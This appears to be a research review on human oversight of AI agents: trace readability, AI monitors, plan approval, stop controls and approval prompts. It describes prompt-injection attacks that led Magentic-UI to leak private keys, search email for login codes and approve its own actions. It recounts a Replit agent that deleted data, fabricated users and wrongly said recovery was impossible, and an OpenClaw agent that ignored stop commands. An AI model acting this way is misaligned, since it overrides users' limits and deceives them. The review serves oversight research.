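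Readers also tend to judge reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people often trusted flawed reasoning if they agreed with the answer. Missing steps were the hardest errors to detect, presumably because there is no false statement to notice.

The layout of the reasoning matters too, though people don't necessarily prefer the layout that works best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and inserted one error into some of the traces. With plain step-by-step text, people located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct traces. With the most popular format, which gave a plan first and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct traces. A format that split the problem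 into smaller questions did almost as well as plain text at locating errors (90.5%) but led to the most false alarms (20.8%).

These traces averaged fewer than four steps, so the 95.5% can't be used to estimate how many mistakes people would find in an agent's log. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could have found the error by comparing them. But the poor result for the plan format fits what happened with Microsoft's flowchart.

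### Measuring whether reasoning is readable

Studies with people are slow, so researchers have looked for measures that developers can apply automatically to each new model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes two ratings from 0 to 4. "Legibility" measures whether the user could follow the reasoning without outside help. Gibberish or text in a language other than the user's scores 0, and text that is easy to follow throughout scores 4. "Coverage" measures whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer.

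Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rates the traces. To test it, the researchers took good traces and encoded the text, translated it into a fictional language or deleted important steps. The ratings fell, as they should. The researchers then used Gemini to rate traces from five models on hard problems the models had solved correctly. As percentages, the legibility scores were between 97% and 100% and the coverage scores were between 95% and 99%.

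These high scores don't mean that people could find errors in the reasoning. The ratings cover only correct answers, and by design they don't account for length or wrong turns, so a trace can score 4 even if nobody would have time to read it.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use a weaker model as the reader. They take a trace that led to a correct answer, show the weaker model the beginning of it, and let it try to finish the problem. They repeat this with longer and longer portions and average the results, which gives the "transfer utility":

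transfer utility = (1/K) × Σₖ a(xₖ)

Here a(xₖ) is the share of problems the weaker model gets right after seeing the first xₖ per cent of the steps, and K is the number of portions tested. If the weaker model solves 20% of the problems after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, the transfer utility is 50%. A trace that skips steps will usually score low because the weaker model can't fill the gaps. A trace that gives away the answer early could score high simply because the weaker model can copy it, but the models' ranking changed little when the researchers used only the portions before the answer.

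Across 84,396 traces from 12 models on maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (rank correlation ρ = −0.39, where −1 would mean that one ranking is the reverse of the other). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility.

The tendency has clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility. The correlation across the 12 models' overall rankings is only about −0.17, so the result suggests that accuracy doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, rather than that better models generally produce less readable reasoning.

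Transfer utility measures how useful a trace is to a model, and a person may need something different. Models with longer traces tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). A small model can use all the extra steps, but they give a person more to read. Roytburg and colleagues leave the comparison with human readers to future work.

The researchers tested whether small models could judge if a complete trace was right. In maths, a small model's error reports were more often correct for traces from models with high transfer utility (ρ = 0.90 for inserted errors). In science, the link disappeared after the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models lacked the necessary facts. People may well have the same problem, because a clear explanation doesn't help much if the reader can't tell whether a stated fact is true.

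### Summaries and unstated reasons

Users often don't see the text these measures rate. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries in place of the raw reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the raw reasoning. Emmons and colleagues rated the raw reasoning, so a model's near-perfect score doesn't apply to the summary users see.

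Even a model's complete reasoning text may not reflect what drove its answer. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it does. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require interpreting the network's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Researchers instead add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours one answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint.

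In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged such hints in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. Someone who read only the answers would never learn about the hints, which is a good reason to show people the reasoning. These measurements are uncertain, though. In the same study, one scoring method classified 69.7% of traces as faithful overall, and another classified 82.6% as faithful.

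Unfaithful reasoning is less of a problem when people are checking an agent's answer than when they are trying to find out why it did something. Emmons and colleagues argue that a model has to write out its working to succeed at hard enough tasks, so a harmful plan that needed much reasoning would leave readable signs. They limit this claim to ordinary behaviour and want separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

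### Pointing to the choices that matter

One way to improve a trace is to make it easier to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program of the same name that divides an agent's record into separate views, including an activity feed, a timeline, its files and its terminal commands. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, using AgentGUI for one record and an existing dashboard for another. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023), and answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard.

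These results are promising for looking things up, but the participants weren't looking for the agent's mistakes. They answered set questions, such as how the agent had spent its time, with guidance on where to find the information. A person who doesn't suspect that an agent guessed a ticket price won't check for that, however well the search works.

Sun and colleagues want software to find such choices for the user. An AI monitor reads the record, picks out decisions that could affect the result, and links each one to the evidence. In October 2026 they published AgentMonBench, which tests monitors on software projects. It has three sets of 100 examples:

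- In the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from the task document, and the monitor has to find choices in the code that the document no longer settles.
- In the second, they changed what the code does without making the existing tests fail. For example, a score that used to count only exact matches might now count similar answers too.
- The third uses the real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. In one, the agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

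The researchers also built a tool, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, that organises the record before the monitor reads it. For a coding session, it groups each request with the agent's actions and response, sorts these groups by task, and keeps links to the original text. The share of real sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose for all eight models tested, from a range of 34% to 55% with the raw record to a range of 37% to 61% with the graph. The gains in naming the decision itself were less consistent, and one model did slightly worse.

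Long records are hard for AI monitors as well as for people. For three of the models, the average share with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues then added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on known problems. Codex told the user about the key issue in none of the tasks without the added review, and in all five with it. In one case, examples derived from the validation data, which should be kept for testing, got into the training data and made a new model look better than it was. Codex reported the leak and kept the old model. In another, a check of an online service had passed using a stored response, and Codex disclosed that it had never tested the live connection.

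Five chosen cases can only illustrate the idea, and the researchers didn't test whether these warnings help people make better decisions. The nearest evidence comes from the Microsoft studies, where participants praised the list of assumptions and sometimes used it to find errors. Some also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work. Two were suspicious of a short or empty list because they thought something was probably missing. Their suspicion was reasonable, since even the best monitors in Sun's test cited none of the correct evidence in 39% of the real sessions.

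## How can a person stay in control of an agent while it works?

A user who spots a guessed ticket price in a finished trace can correct the total, but that is too late if the agent has already bought the tickets. People therefore also need ways to act before and during a task. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the job with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the finished work.

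Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, gives the user a control for nearly every stage of a task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) uses the example of an employee booking a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. Before the agent starts, the employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in its plan. During the task, they interrupt the agent to click on a different seat, enter their payment details and approve the booking.

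### Agreeing a plan

Magentic-UI asks the user a question if a request seems unclear, then drafts a plan as a list of steps in plain language, such as "find the latest papers" followed by "create a file from the results". The user can edit the list directly, describe a change in the chat or ask for a new plan. The agent doesn't start carrying out the plan until the user accepts it.

A plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request or chosen a poor method. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a laptop charger and gets a plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft officially sells that charger can change the website in the plan before the agent wastes time. The 12 participants in their study mostly edited plans to add personal preferences, which the agent could hardly have guessed.

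An accepted plan only loosely constrains the agent. One step can cover many actions, and the researchers often saw the agent do more than the step described. Three participants complained that the agent had ignored their changes. A plan also can't reveal errors that arise later, such as a misread price.

Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 test questions to measure how much a user's help improves an agent's accuracy. Working alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. With hints from a simulated user who had seen a human-written solution, it answered 51.9% correctly. Planning can't account for the whole gain, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

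### Do people notice a flawed plan?

Real users had much less success in an experiment reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The researchers expected that editing a plan would make people more critical of it, much as debugging makes programmers look for faults. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The agent's first plan was correct for half of the tasks and flawed for the rest.

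He et al. compared four groups of people. One could edit the plans, one could check and change each action as the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan. The researchers counted trust as well placed if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

Trust was well placed about 50% of the time in all four groups, and the table shows why. Its trust figures come from the group that could not change anything, so everyone in that group judged the same plans.

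| Task | First plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

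On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. Half of the plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also score 50%.

Involvement helped with some errors and caused others. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. A few people fixed this by editing the plan. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check each action caught this more often, though more than three quarters of them still got a wrong result. On the three tasks whose plans were already correct, editing made the plans worse on average. Across all six tasks, the agent got 54% right with no involvement and 56% with involvement in both stages, which isn't a significant difference. People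 who took part in both stages also reported a higher mental load.

The success rates are weak evidence about current agents, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5. The rigid plan format also caused some of the damage, because a participant could break it by deleting a detail that looked unnecessary. The finding about trust is harder to dismiss, because a newer model's flawed plans are likely to look at least as plausible.

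Plans did help in a more recent comparison. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four oversight strategies on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's chances of correcting such actions, once visible, to the same degree. Perhaps a written plan keeps the agent on course even when the user barely reads it, which would fit both experiments.

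Chen and colleagues also found that people with a control available didn't always step in at risky moments. Whether they did depended partly on whether they recognised that the moment needed their judgement.

### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

Some controls don't depend on anyone noticing an error. In Magentic-UI, the user can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent has to ask before visiting any others. The agent's code runs in a sandbox without access to most of the user's files, and the agent uses a separate browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. These limits can stop the agent from acting outside its task, even in ways the user never thought to forbid.

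Mozannar and colleagues tested the safeguards with 24 attacks. Some used prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant for the agent. None of the attacks worked with the safeguards on. Without them, the agent followed injected instructions to send out private keys that give access to other computers, and to search the user's email for one-time login codes. The researchers also got the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, and approval and stop buttons give a user little control if the agent can press them too.

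Tight limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits also don't prevent mistakes within the permitted area. An agent that may visit only the aquarium's official website can still choose the wrong ticket there.

People sometimes write their limits into the prompt instead, which is much weaker. In 2025, an entrepreneur named Lemkin was building a software prototype with Replit's coding agent and wrote his most important constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives from his database and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case from a report in Fortune.

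An instruction in a prompt, even in capital letters, makes some actions less likely but can't rule them out. If the agent's database account had allowed it to read records but not delete them, the database would have rejected any delete command the model produced.

### Watching and interrupting

While Magentic-UI works, users can watch the browser live and follow the plan on a progress bar, which can help them notice when the agent makes mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. One participant who had asked for a weekend day saw the agent pick Monday prices, and another saw it look for hotels on a blog instead of a travel site. Users can pause the agent at any point.

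Few people want to watch an agent for long. Several participants wanted it to run in the background, and one said that watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose". But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users have to find and define a problem before they can take control to fix it. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that they have to do this before a small deviation becomes a serious failure.

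Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on how people control agents. It analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Users can turn off these requests. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

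Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder read the same figures less favourably, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The data fit Anthropic's interpretation, but they don't show that the new strategy works as well as the old one. Someone who stops approving each action loses the chance to refuse it, so some of the extra interruptions replace refusals. Anthropic also doesn't report how many errors either group missed. *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study of programmers working with agents, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioural oversight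 is what they did to check, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with the defect. Interruptions are evidence only of behavioural oversight.

Timing also makes it hard to stay in control. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and react. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch attentively for that long.

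An agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An agent can stop even when the user isn't paying attention, but it has to recognise its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Magentic-UI's designers told it to ask for help only after it had failed to solve a problem itself. Five of the 12 participants in its user study wanted it to ask more questions when a task was vague, for example about their budget before it recommended restaurants.

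### A stop control that doesn't rely on the model

A stop command only helps if the agent obeys it. Huang describes how Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept deleting until she ended the program by hand.

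Her first instruction stopped working once it left the context, as any correction typed into a chat would. The stop commands were also unreliable because a typed message can affect the agent only after the software adds it to the context, and even then the agent stops only if the model follows it. If the agent has gone wrong because the model is ignoring or misreading instructions, another instruction is unlikely to help.

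To delete an email, a model writes a command that ordinary software carries out. A reliable stop control therefore acts on that software, so that no further commands run whatever the model writes. In Yue's case, ending the program did this, and cutting off the agent's access to the email account would also have worked. The control also has to be within the user's reach. Yue had only a chat on her phone, where an instruction to stop looked like any other message.

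### Redirecting and taking over

People often want to correct an agent without ending its work. In Magentic-UI, a user can pause the agent and explain what is wrong or change the remaining steps. This suits errors the agent can fix once it knows about them, such as searching the wrong kind of website. Ten of the 12 participants changed the plan during a task, with mixed results. One said the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do" and didn't adapt when they added an option.

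Taking over is better when the agent can't do a step or the user doesn't want it to. The user can take control immediately by clicking in the agent's browser, for instance to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated programs) or choose a seat. Some participants wanted to enter all passwords and other sensitive details themselves, while others preferred the convenience of an agent that already had them.

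Handing control back to the agent can cause errors. Magentic-UI reminds users to tell the agent what they changed, because the agent may otherwise continue as if nothing had happened. If a user picks a different shuttle seat without saying so, the agent could pick the old one again.

Both controls work best if the user is there when the error happens. People who came back to a task later often wanted a different control. Four participants asked to change a step that the agent had already finished and rerun the task from that point.

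### Going back to an earlier step

PISTA, an agent for Excel spreadsheets, lets a person stay in control while it works. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first tested a simpler version with eight people. It paused after every step and let users correct it. The participants liked being able to follow the work, but five were reluctant to make corrections because they couldn't predict how later steps would be affected, and they couldn't go back.

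PISTA is designed to pause only when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains what it did and can show the formula and the cells involved. Someone checking a formula that fills 500 cells can read it once instead of inspecting every cell.

If the user corrects a step that later steps depend on, PISTA starts a new branch. It redoes the later steps from the corrected one and keeps the original version, so the user can switch between the two and compare them. This meets Shneiderman's requirement that operations be reversible. In the main study, 15 of the 16 participants used branches.

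In that study, each participant did one 15-minute task with PISTA and another with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. With PISTA, people felt more in control and explained in more detail what the agent had done. Their instructions also averaged 13 words instead of 28, because they could correct one step without restating the whole task.

Participants' results were hardly better with PISTA. They completed 53% of the subtasks with it and 50% with the other agent. They detected 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75, but this count includes problems that the tool pointed out. In the terms of *Looks Fine to Me*, PISTA clearly improved perceived oversight, but there is little sign that it improved effective oversight.

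Sabouri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work aren't enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because they compared PISTA with an agent that offered only a summary. To test the claim, they would have to compare PISTA with a well-designed review tool, such as one that shows the same formulas and explanations after the agent has finished. The results of He and colleagues also count against a general version of the claim, since their participants took part in both planning and execution and still trusted the plans that were wrong.

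Participants trusted PISTA more, which the researchers treat as a benefit. But one participant said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. This is an early sign of over-reliance, because nearly half of the subtasks were still incomplete or wrong.

### Where undo stops working

PISTA can return to an earlier step because it saves the spreadsheet's state at each one, and the agent changes only the spreadsheet. Many agents also act on things outside their workspace. Magentic-UI regularly saves its internal state so that users can resume a session, but restoring that state wouldn't cancel a pizza order. Once an agent has sent an email, the recipient has a copy that an undo button can't reliably remove. The sender can follow up with an apology or correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

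Whether a deletion can be undone depends on whether someone has kept a copy. When Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether he could recover his data, it wrongly told him that he couldn't. An interface should therefore show which backups exist and let the user restore them without asking the agent that deleted the data.

Irreversible actions are rare so far. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions of agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That would still be about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million actions. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work, so the share of irreversible actions may rise as agents take on more customer service and finance.

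Designers can have an agent do the reversible part of a task first, since not every action can be undone. An agent can save an email as a draft, fill a shopping cart without paying or move files to the trash instead of erasing them. The user can then check the result while it's still easy to change. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers decide explicitly what oversight to require for each kind of risky action, including payments, deletions and messages to other people. Magentic-UI's developers labelled every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Scrolling a page never needs permission, uploading a file always does, and a second model decides whether possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, need it.

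## Do approval prompts stop dangerous actions?

Labelling payments and deletions as risky protects users only if they refuse the ones that shouldn't go ahead. For this, many agents rely on approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse one proposed action. The best data on how people answer these prompts come from Claude Code.

### Commands approved, plans rejected

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

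The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe, but thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The figure for plans at least shows that users are willing to say no.

Users can compare a plain-language plan with what they want, but a permission prompt usually shows a command whose effects they have to work out themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

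When users reject a plan, they may just prefer a different approach, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught a mistake. Participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted most of the flawed plans they saw. People seem fairly good at judging whether a plan is what they want, but much worse at judging whether it will work or what a command will do to their files.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were more careful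 about destructive commands and access to secrets. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely to read them.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after accounting for how much each developer used agents. We can't tell why from a survey, but the result gives little reason to expect that another warning about dangerous commands would help much.

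### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

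The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic classifier, a second model that judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that it had allowed. By subtraction, testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
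|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would raise the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, where a second check would have been most useful. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. Some commands were presumably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

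Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

These numbers may not apply to every approval. Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make the classifier the default. The testers worked in a prepared environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at stake. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The dangerous command also appeared among routine prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to an occasional request to approve a payment. The study also doesn't include how often the classifier blocked safe commands, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

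Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It detected such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own settings and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

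### What the classifier gets wrong

An earlier evaluation provides some of the missing data on false alarms. In March 2026, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, so that rate is uncertain, but these cases are probably closer to everyday problems than the clearly dangerous commands in the tester study.

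The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't affect the decision. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check with written reasoning then clears most of those harmless actions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

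In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

Users are much better placed to judge this kind of case, because they know what they meant. The tester study could hardly measure that advantage, since the testers weren't working on their own projects. Its finding that people add almost nothing to the classifier therefore applies best to spotting dangerous commands. People may add more when judging whether they asked for an action.

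In March, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But most users now start with the classifier, which Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation lists as the default for new terminal and VS Code sessions. Users can choose manual approval instead.

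Automatic approval can leave users unsure what they have allowed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### Why people stop looking

People who answer prompts all day know that their attention slips, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may well be higher.

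*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies several explanations from automation research to agents. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is loss of vigilance, since people find it hard to keep watching for a problem that rarely occurs.

A third explanation is what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. The operator is then least prepared to step in when the system fails, which is when they are most needed. A programmer who has let an agent write all the database code for a year may no longer notice that a command deletes the wrong table.

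Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. They say current products make this worse by showing people too much detail and constantly asking for approval. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users must authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is already under way, rather than evaluate a list of results.

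The evidence that supervisors' attention fades is persuasive, but there is less evidence that they lose skill. The tester study shows a decline within single sessions, which fits fading vigilance or habit. Skill loss would take much longer to develop. As evidence for it, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of other automated systems, early research on people writing essays with language models, and developers' own accounts, but they don't follow people who supervise agents over months or years.

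Fatigue also can't explain most of the testers' failures, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work. Others may not have understood the commands, a problem that rest would do little to fix.

### Making approval more demanding

Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces to make people think before they approve something important. A user might have to write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest that employers could rotate reviewers between tasks, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

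They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. The tester study did essentially this, and most testers would have failed the check. An employer could give reviewers who miss an error a break or more training, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge performance.

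This position paper doesn't test the remedies on people supervising agents. It also notes early evidence that users tend to dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. Time is another obstacle. If a developer spent 20 seconds explaining each of 100 approvals a day, that would take more than half an hour, and many developers would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

Deliberate friction therefore makes sense for only a few decisions. Mitchell and colleagues seem to agree, since they also recommend automatic checks that need no judgement and reviewing related actions in batches. Their approach conflicts with Anthropic's less than it first appears. It is harder to determine which decisions should still go to a person.

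### Would fewer prompts be enough?

A simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how asking less could catch more. It assumes that a reviewer's reliability falls with the number of prompts:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of prompts so far and C is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 proposed actions, which a model had scored for risk. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked about all 125, compared with 42% when it asked only about the riskiest 64%. Asking about even fewer let more dangerous actions through, because the system then approved too many of them by itself.

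The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The tester study supports the curve's decline but not its starting point of 100%, because people who had seen few prompts caught only 17% of the dangerous commands. On those figures, preventing fatigue would raise the share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch by about 12 percentage points, but they would still approve most of them.

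People can do much better when they understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The prompts described each action in plain language, and people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task.

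Yan's result can't be compared directly with the one from the professional testers. Unwanted actions were common in Yan's simulated day, some were fairly harmless, such as buying an airport lounge pass, and nothing real was at stake. But the result fits the idea that people refuse more often when a prompt describes what will happen.

A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model approved the rest. The ten included all seven unwanted actions, and people blocked 54% of those actions. Fewer prompts brought no visible improvement, though even the full set of 18 was probably too small to tire anyone.

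A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor measure of how well they were protected.

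Users may also write standing rules to escape the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who has clicked "approve" twenty times may be tired, and if the interface then offers to stop asking, they may accept a standing rule for that reason.

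### When should an agent ask?

Prompts can also come at intervals, so that a person reviews several steps at once. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate when these checks would save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise agents and found a common pattern. People looked at the result, searched for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo the later steps. The model estimates the time for this process:

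T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σₘ qₘ × [dₘ + fₘ + rₘ + V(m − 1)]

Here i is the last step the user confirmed and j is the step after which the agent next asks. Confirming takes time c. P is the chance that all the steps between are correct, in which case the remaining work takes V(j). If something has gone wrong, qₘ is the chance that step m was the first error. The user then needs time dₘ to find it and fₘ to explain the correction, and the agent needs rₘ to redo the work. The software works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the check that gives the lowest expected time at each point.

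In the researchers' shopping task, the agent had eight steps and an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, and each step took 20 seconds to redo. The chance of a perfect run was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, redoing all eight steps takes 160 seconds. A check after step four would cut that to 80 seconds, but if the only error is in step eight, the earlier check just adds time.

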